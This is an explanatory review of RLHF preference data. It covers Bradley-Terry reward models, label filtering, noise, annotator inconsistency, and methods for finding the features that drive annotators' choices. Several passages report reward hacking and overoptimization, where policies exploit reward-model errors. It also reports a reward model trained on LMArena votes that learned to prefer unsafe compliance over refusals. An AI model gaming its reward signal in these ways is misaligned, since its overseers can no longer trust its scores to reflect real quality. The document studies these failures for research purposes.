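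The second sum is the same whichever response won, so for a given set of compared pairs, the fit depends on the annotators' choices only through the sum of the winners' features. If each response has a feature of its own, this sum gives the win totals. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model represents a text with 4,096 features, so a million labels would affect such a fit only through 4,096 sums.

This summary omits patterns that win totals would retain. If length is the only feature, annotators who like long answers to medical questions and short answers to legal ones could produce the same sum, and therefore the same weight on length, as annotators with the opposite tastes.

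In most large reward models, training also changes the features, so the likelihood generally doesn't reduce to a fixed set of sums, and the only sufficient summary may be the dataset itself. A neural network can capture far more detail than a linear model, and may even memorize individual labels, but developers can't use its weights to calculate how well a different model, such as one that allows cycles, would fit the original comparisons.

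### Strength, ties, disagreement and reasons

Some information is lost before fitting begins. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the data behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers indicated how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, with no ties.

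Dropping slight preferences removes uncertain labels, but it also changes the choice probabilities. Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators clearly prefer A, 20 slightly prefer A, 20 slightly prefer B and 20 clearly prefer B. With all the votes included, A gets 60% and a score margin of 0.41. Without the slight preferences, A gets two thirds of the votes and a margin of 0.69. A reader could not tell from the fitted scores that the filter had caused the difference.

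It is less clear how much recording the strength of preferences would improve a reward model. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that strength is hard to infer from choices alone when each pair appears only once. Their method sorts comparisons by a sign of strength, such as a quick decision, and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger margins. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four labels per pair, along with how strong their preferences were and the reasons for them.

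Agreement among the four annotators helped most, raising the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and matching that fit's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators were also filling in the other fields. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't record agreement.

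How ties are handled can change the size of the scores even more. If 80 of 100 annotators call two responses equally good, 15 prefer A and 5 prefer B, dropping the ties gives A 75% of the votes and a margin of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 55% and a margin of 0.20. Neither margin shows that most annotators saw no difference. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* discusses versions of the model, dating from 1970, that treat a tie as a separate outcome.

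Margins also shrink when annotators label carelessly, so carelessness is hard to distinguish from disagreement. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four public datasets and retrained reward models. Accuracy fell fairly little until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed, although one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF at 30%. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

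Random label errors can shrink the margin between two scores without changing their order. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and random errors reverse 30% of the labels, A still wins 66% of the recorded comparisons, but its margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. If annotators were actually split 66–34 and every label were correct, the margin would be the same.

A binary label also omits the annotator's reason. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, and the label doesn't record whether the link impressed them or the rest of the response was better. Generative reward models write out reasons, which *CAMEL* (2026) describes as an advantage over purely numerical scores. But the model generates these reasons, and they may not match the annotator's.

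Developers can exclude whole categories of judgment from the data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta excluded every comparison in which annotators chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. Scores fitted to the remaining data can't show how often annotators chose the unsafe one.

Finally, you can't tell from the scores who the annotators were, and public documentation rarely includes this information. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed documents on six families of models from five companies. The documents mostly explained the annotation format, but contained little about how developers selected and trained annotators, how annotators' backgrounds might have affected the data, or how developers chose prompts and filtered the results.

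### Scores for responses unlike any that people compared

A reward model gives a score to any text, and you can't tell from the score whether the text resembles anything annotators judged. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that standard reward models ignore the uncertainty from limited data. It describes models that also predict an upper and a lower bound for each score.

Suppose annotators compared only answers of 100 to 400 words, and chose an answer 62% of the time when it was 100 words longer than its rival. A linear model fitted to these choices adds 0.5 points per 100 words. It scores a 2,000-word answer 8 points above a 400-word one, which implies a win rate of 99.97%, although no annotator judged an answer that long. With a drift penalty β of 1, the ideal policy's odds of writing the longer answer rather than the shorter one are about 3,000 times the starting model's.

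Developers can detect some of these gaps from the comparisons. In a linear model, the connectivity measure that Pukdee and colleagues propose is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. This value measures how much the compared responses differ in the direction where they differ least. If they never differ in some feature, the value is zero and the data don't determine that feature's weight, even though the finished model still has a weight for it.

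These gaps become a practical problem during training, when the policy can drift towards text the reward model overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on the kinds of responses annotators compared and its accuracy on the trained policy's responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of this drift to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

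Researchers call the result overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing that the gap between the two grows predictably. It reports the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished answers, and notes that overoptimization can begin before the first pass through the data ends.

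To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of every response, so they often replace human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each prompt, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. A square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimization methods. Developers who rely on human annotators can't plot such a curve for their own system without collecting new judgments. The gold model scores every response on one consistent scale, so the study leaves out disagreement between annotators and cyclic preferences.

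Developers who still have their comparisons can run a partial check. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy on one model's scores. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The check can't detect errors that both models share, such as scoring responses with broken links too highly.

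Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses can fill some of the gaps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates several rounds of this. In one of its settings, each reward model is trained on just the latest round of data, which is the only option for developers who have deleted the earlier rounds.

A reward model's scores can be unreliable even for responses close to its training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with DPO at different values of β. As β increased, the policies' responses moved closer to the average of the reward model's training examples, but a group of reward models became more uncertain about them. The paper attributes this partly to the responses being less varied. Distance from an average is also a crude measure of coverage, because a response can resemble typical training text and still differ from the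 alternatives in a way that no annotator judged.

Even comparisons that cover every response may not be enough for DPO to improve a policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and a policy too simple to represent the true scores. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, the wrong direction or not at all. The trained policy contains no record of those frequencies.

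### What querying a reward model can recover

Researchers who have access to a finished reward model can still learn a great deal from it. They can score any two responses, or add a heading or a caveat to one of them and see how its score changes. But access has been a problem. Lambert and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

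*One Bias After Another* (2026) adjusted how reward models treat expressions of uncertainty and examined 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the adjustment changed which answer a model preferred. A language model acting as judge rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred answers at 3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the answers preferred before. Experiments like this can show that a reward model has a tendency, but not where it came from. Annotators may have disliked hedging, or the hedged answers in the training data may have been worse for other reasons.

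| Question | Reward model alone | With the stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses scores higher? | Yes | Yes |
| Does adding a caveat lower the score? | Yes | Yes, using the reward model as well |
| Did annotators compare responses like these? | No, though several models' disagreement may give a hint | Yes |
| Did annotators disagree about a pair? | No | Only with several labels for the pair |
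| Do the majority preferences form a cycle? | No | Only with closed loops and enough labels |
| Why did an annotator choose this response? | No | Only if the annotator recorded a reason |

Some checks need both the model and the data. Wang and colleagues also used the average margins from their ten reward models to look for doubtful labels in HH-RLHF. An average near zero suggested a weak preference, and a negative average suggested a wrong label. In one example the average was −5.86, so the models scored the rejected response far above the preferred one, a conflict that could be found only because the label had been kept. However, the ten models learned from the same data, so they may share its errors.

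Querying a fitted reward model cannot show whether the annotators' preferences satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption. Margins between scores always add up, so a model trained on the 10-10-4 results would never reproduce the cycle in them. However many new comparisons researchers sampled from its scores, the choices would follow the Bradley-Terry formula, whatever the original annotators had chosen.

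## What researchers find when they analyse preference datasets

A reward model predicts which of two responses annotators will choose, but it does not explain why. Researchers who still have the comparisons can look for an explanation by checking which features the chosen responses share. They can also test the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that annotators had a preference to report.

### Finding features without choosing them in advance

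Many studies of preference data begin with a hypothesis, for example that annotators favor long answers, and then test it. They can only find what the researchers thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features automatically. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The method has three steps:

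1. Find out how the responses in each pair differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to summarize each difference with a few features from a fixed set. They used a set of 32 features, with about four active for each pair.
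2. Describe the features in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments are significantly correlated with the autoencoder's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.
3. Relate the features to the labels. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in length.

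The last step resembles the linear reward model described earlier, except that people can read what these features mean.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, which are the ways in which the paired responses differ. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels can show whether people like formality. Expressed preferences are the features that actually predict which response wins. The distinction follows from how a dataset comes about:

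$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \text{label}) = \underbrace{P(x)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)}_{\text{what is measurable}} \cdot \underbrace{P(\text{label} \mid x, y_1, y_2)}_{\text{what is expressed}}$$

Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but they saw different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses meant to have "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment or offer practical steps. Annotators in the two projects could therefore express quite different preferences, whatever their own values were. Before paying for any labels, developers can check which differences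 a set of responses leaves out.

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the labels. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor is more confident in response A for a randomly chosen comparison that A won than for one that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

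That share varied from 93% on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to 30% on HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the method looks at the responses without their prompts. When the researchers let a different predictor account for how response and prompt interact, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The lists of features are also incomplete. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct ones the method found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72.

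Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, which allowed a separate check of the features. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the four features most active for that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random inactive features instead. The features clearly relate to people's stated reasons, although the match rate for inactive features shows that a loose match is easy to find.

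### Datasets that disagree with each other

The effects below are changes in a response's win rate, in percentage points, when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
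| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps over advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A few preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, appear in almost every dataset. Most are specific to one dataset, and some conflict. Movva and colleagues compared datasets on the same features by having a language model judge 10,000 response pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature compared.

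Developers often train one reward model on a mixture of such datasets. Suppose informal responses win 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. If nothing in a pair shows which dataset it came from, the best fit gives informality no effect and predicts 50% for both, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. Datasets can conflict even when their annotators share the same values, since a joke may suit a casual Reddit thread but be a poor reply to someone who wants help.

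Movva and colleagues state that all these effects are correlations, so they can't be sure that a feature caused the choice. The 34-point penalty for sustainability, for example, probably arose because annotators were rejecting answers that wandered off the subject. When the researchers read the comparisons, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even where a user asks about it, because it can learn correlations that aren't causal.

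The 31-point penalty for refusals was the largest effect on LMArena. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. To test how this affects a reward model, Movva and colleagues trained one on the LMArena votes and measured its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in its other scores.

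The improved model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong, and Movva and colleagues didn't train a policy in the experiment. They also replaced the voters' judgment with their own, so the reversed labels no longer record what the voters wanted. They could do this selectively because they knew which comparisons produced the effect. When they recalculated LMArena's language model ratings with the same 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

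Community Alignment also records who supplied each label, so the researchers could estimate how much each preference varies from person to person. Annotators varied most in whether they preferred prose or bulleted lists, with almost twice as much variation as on any other question. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Giving each annotator their own weight for this feature, based on up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC on their remaining choices by as much as 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it doesn't require the model to adapt to anyone's politics.

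### Turning labels into written principles

Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2025, compresses a set of preference labels into such a list. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals and tests them on the data to select a short list.

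Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method by taking ten preferences from each method for each of five datasets. Of the 50 preferences from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels after controlling for the others from that method, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and missed LMArena's preferences for unsafe answers and for formatting. But 21 of these principles remained significant in a regression that included both sets, so they contain information that Movva and colleagues' method missed.

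A similar approach can predict choices well even with little data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people prefer answers that draw on stored information about them. A language model read ten labeled comparisons at a time and suggested criteria, which the researchers merged into a list of about twelve. They then fitted a logistic regression to weight the criteria. On 291 clear preferences, this model picked the preferred answer 72.8% of the time. A language model judging the pairs directly was right 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. These automatic judges also chose the personalized answer considerably more often than the users did.

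A list of principles doesn't settle what annotators should do when two principles conflict. For example, when someone describes worrying symptoms, a reassuring answer may be less accurate than one that increases their anxiety. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators resolve such conflicts, using the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair, if either, better followed each of 21 principles taken from an earlier project.

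The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. For each conflict, Buyl and colleagues recorded which principle matched the annotator's choice. They then fitted scores to these wins and losses with the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula, scoring principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every conflict, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked near the top. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm.

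In other pairs, at least one principle favored one response and none favored the other. The annotators chose the response that no principle favored in 28.9% of these pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is a strong word given that nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21 principles and that a pair counts as a consensus even if just one principle applies. The result also depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgment. When GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mostly shows that its judgments are consistent. Random labels would go against the consensus 50% of the time, so the annotators' choices largely follow the principles.

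The researchers also measured how far models' rankings of the principles differed from the annotators', on a scale where 0% means identical and 100% means completely reversed. Two reward models that they trained on HH-RLHF differed by 14.3% and 20.5%. Language models trained on those reward models' scores differed by 71.2% and 43.9%, about the same as before training. This suggests that the reward models learned the annotators' priorities but the language models did not. However, the researchers measured a language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two responses, and a model might follow the annotators' priorities when writing responses but not when judging them.

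### Asking people whether the inference is correct

A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably cares about class sizes, not alphabetical order. People make such inferences easily, but a standard preference model treats every difference between two options as a possible reason for the choice. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried to solve this problem by showing people the model's inferences and letting them make corrections.

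Their method first has a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. It condenses these reasons into a small number of dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity for films. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use a Bradley-Terry fit to turn these judgments into scores. For each dimension, they then find the direction in an embedding model's 4,096-number representation that best predicts the scores.

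In two experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each participant made 20 choices, far too few to estimate 4,096 separate weights but enough to say something about ten dimensions. In two of the three experimental conditions, the screen showed three inferences after each choice, for example that the participant likes emotional films. Participants could either confirm or remove each inference, or change it on a five-level scale. The researchers then estimated each participant's weights θ by minimizing

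$$\underbrace{-\sum_t \log \sigma(u_t^{\top}\theta)}_{\text{choices}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2}_{\text{keeps weights small}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2}_{\text{corrections}}$$

where u_t is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the ten dimensions, and θ̄ summarizes the participant's corrections. With μ at zero, this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on large weights.

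Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The corrections had a smaller and less consistent effect:

| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming or removing inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Changing inferences on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

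The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. As choices accumulated, models with and without corrections became about equally accurate.

Participants preferred the corrected summary of their tastes in every condition, including the one where corrections didn't improve predictions. People may therefore approve of a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for language-model responses, such as conciseness and clarity, but didn't test them with participants. These dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, so the method might work less well for language-model responses.

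### Explanations people like and explanations that help

An accurate record of people's preferences can still be the wrong data for a particular purpose. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied explanations meant to help people decide whether a person or an AI system wrote a short text. Each explanation listed things to look for but gave no verdict. The researchers collected 18,891 comparisons in which people chose the explanation they preferred, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them, and used its scores to train a language model.

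They also trained a language model in a different way. They first built a model that predicts what a reader will decide, using 21,263 decisions that people had made after reading a text and an explanation. They then rewarded the language model for explanations that made a correct decision more likely. In a randomized experiment, 1,277 people judged texts with explanations from one of six methods or with no explanation.

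Participants who saw no explanation were right an estimated 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 63.8% among those who saw explanations trained on decisions. No other method, including training on preferences, raised accuracy above 55.2%. On AI-written texts, participants who saw the preference-trained explanations were right less than 45% of the time, no better than those who saw no explanation.

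To find out why, Shu and colleagues examined the explanations. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could mention the neatly balanced emotions, which suggest an AI system, or the informal language, which suggests a person. GPT-5.4 classified each explanation by the kind of author its hints suggested. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the decision-trained explanations suggested AI authorship, compared with under 40% for every other method.

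The untrained model's explanations had the same bias, so training on preferences may not have caused it, but the training didn't remove it either. Preference labels aren't direct evidence of the bias, because people can like an explanation that leads them to the wrong answer. The researchers could see the problem because they had also recorded people's decisions and knew who had written each text.

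### Whether a label records a preference

All these studies assume that annotators have preferences and that labels record them. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on research from the 1960s onwards showing that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, the same people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Later experiments showed that wording can change people's choices. For example, people respond differently to a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

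Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four categories:

| Category | What lies behind the response | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | Very different ratings for the same trivial content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with the wording or context | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
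| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | A high rating for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Stable answers across time and wording | Use it for training |

The researchers accept that many comparisons probably reflect genuine preferences, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. They are mainly concerned about questions of values, where people are more likely to lack a settled view.

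A Bradley-Terry model can't separate these categories. If someone would choose A over B 75% of the time, the model assigns a margin of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this reasonably describes a person who weighs two real considerations differently on different days. But the model would give the same margin if the person had no view and tended to pick whichever response came first.

Researchers examined two datasets in which people give ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM people rate responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers looked at cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because the researchers themselves considered one of the two prompts more harmful in 392 of the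 673 cases, so a difference in those ratings could be correct.

In the 44 clearest cases of inconsistency in PRISM, an annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same language model to the same prompt. One annotator scored a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

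The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but this result partly follows from their method. They couldn't observe what annotators were thinking, so they considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Inconsistent ratings could also come from stable preferences, because PRISM's annotators judge responses from several models in each turn. The same greeting might deserve a low score next to three better ones and a high score next to three worse ones. Because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

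The PluriHarms data includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent except for wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In two of the pairs, these differences canceled out, and both versions had nearly the same average. In the third, which asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one version averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7. This matters for reward models because differences that cancel out only add noise, while a consistent effect of wording would change the scores. But the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. The higher-rated one asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for maximum power output while suppressing automatic shutdown.

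### What happens when researchers drop inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the majority's verdict. They report that dropping the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In this test, however, "inconsistent" doesn't mean that people changed their answers. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

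$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of one person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 has a high variance within the theme, even if they would give the same ratings again. The measure may therefore give worse scores to annotators who notice real differences between prompts. Most annotators scored below 1, meaning that they rated prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts, which is evidence that their ratings carry information.

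To obtain the 18.6% figure, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if a majority rated it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Small panels also vary by chance, so some verdicts on borderline prompts could change whichever annotators they drop.

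The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive, but the scale's upper limit could produce a similar pattern. When nearly everyone rates a theme close to 100, ratings have little room to vary, so high ratings also look consistent. Dropping either half of the annotators would move the overall average by only about half of the 13.2-point gap. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether any such filtering improves a reward model.

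These figures don't apply directly to comparisons. Someone who rates two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 another has changed both ratings by 20 points but would choose the same answer both times. A comparison also gives the annotator a fixed alternative to judge the response against. Ratings can therefore change while choices stay the same, so 18.6% is not an estimate of how many pairwise majorities would change.

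An annotator who sees no difference between two greetings must still pick one if the format doesn't allow ties. Random picks shrink the gap between the two responses' fitted scores, as careless labels do. If annotators instead fall back on something easy to see, such as length or formatting, the labels will consistently favor it, and the reward model will score it highly as if people valued it. Some of the formatting effects on LMArena could arise this way, although many voters may find structured answers easier to read.

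Repeating a comparison can reveal random picks and changes of mind, but it can miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer consistently, and a reward model fitted to their answers would still average two different criteria. To detect this, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the instructions or compare how different groups use the same criterion.

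### Repeating comparisons after three days

The small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, introduced in the section on transitivity, directly tested whether choices are stable. The ten participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they were well placed to judge. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

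The remaining choices weren't all reversals, because participants could also say that the two answers were about the same. The sample is too small to establish that stronger preferences are more stable, though we would expect them to be. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 74% for "slightly better". The true uncertainty is probably greater, because all the answers came from only ten people.

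The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on "much better" choices, so the 72.8% accuracy reported above rests on 291 comparisons. That accuracy is close to the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated such choices, but this doesn't mean the model had reached the highest accuracy possible. If every changed answer were a reversal, the calculation in the section on transitivity would imply that people pick their usual favorite about 85% of the time, and a perfect predictor of those favorites would therefore be right about 85% of the time.

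## The argument that preference data is consumed instead of analysed

Developers collect comparisons to train a reward model or a policy, and often put them to no other use. Several researchers object that the comparisons are also evidence of what developers are teaching their models, and that hardly anyone examines this evidence. Their objection amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Preference data contains information about what developers are teaching a model that the reward model doesn't display.
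2. That information affects how the trained model behaves.
3. Developers can extract it at a reasonable cost.
4. In usual practice, they don't.

The conclusion is that developers should keep preference data and study it as well as train on it. A developer who stores the data after training but never examines it learns no more from it than one who deletes it.

Movva and colleagues come closest to defending the whole argument. They write that reward models can predict people's choices but not explain them, and they offer their method as a practical way to find the reasons. Lambert and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that fitting a reward model at best compresses many different rewards into one function, and that its accuracy on held-out comparisons is unlikely to reveal conflicts in the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) asks whether developers can inspect a preference dataset before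 training and decide, concept by concept, what a model may learn from it. Shen and colleagues note that many researchers have worked on new training algorithms and relatively few on the datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues write that the field has put "almost no effort" into asking whether the recorded responses are preferences at all.

### An early complaint, and written principles as the remedy

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made a similar complaint in *Constitutional AI*. They observed that RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of human labels, which often remain private. They argued that even publishing the labels would reveal little about the aims of training, because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize" the combined effect of so many.

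They therefore proposed that, if nobody can summarize the labels, developers should write their aims down in a form short enough to read. A language model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harmful answers, and a language model then judged which response better followed one of about ten principles. The team trained a reward model on these judgments, together with human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

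Anyone can read ten principles and object to one of them, which is an advantage over a file of labels. Bai and colleagues admitted choosing theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended studying such principles carefully because they contain so little information. But a language model has to interpret the principles to pick the winner of each comparison, and the reward model learns from its choices. If the language model tended to pick the longer response when neither was harmful, readers could discover this from the stored comparisons but not from the principles.

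The claim that nobody can summarize so many labels is also less true than it was in 2022. The lists of features and principles described in the previous section summarize datasets of this size. But they are incomplete, particularly for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset.

### Probing the reward model directly

One objection to the argument is that developers don't need the comparisons because they can examine the finished reward model. Lambert and colleagues themselves recommend comparing its scores for potentially harmful and neutral texts, and searching for strings that receive unexpectedly high or low scores. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's internal representations. Researchers gather comparisons that focus on one quality, such as harmlessness or coherence, calculate the central point of the model's representations of them, and measure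 how close other comparisons lie to that point.

This objection is a good one for RLHF, because the policy learns only from the reward model's scores. If annotators disliked hedging but the reward model failed to learn this, the policy won't learn it either. The reward model is therefore more direct evidence of what the policy is learning to do than the comparisons are.

The comparisons are better evidence about the annotators than the reward model is, including whether they agreed and which kinds of responses they never saw. The comparisons also matter more in DPO, where developers have no separate reward model to probe. The probing method just described requires comparisons sorted by quality, so it doesn't replace preference data entirely.

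Outside researchers also have limited access to reward models. Lambert and colleagues point out that anyone can search for weaknesses in a public chatbot, even if its developer shares nothing about its own tests. Nobody outside the company can test a private reward model this way, and the developer may reuse that model to train later ones.

### Correlations that a model can learn

Analyses of preference data mostly find correlations, so a developer may not know what to do with the results. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, but the accurate answers in a dataset happen to contain more numbered lists. An analysis will find that answers with lists win more often.

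The correlation between lists and annotators' choices does not reliably show why the annotators chose as they did. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a reward model could learn to favor lists anyway, and the developer would want to know that before training a policy.

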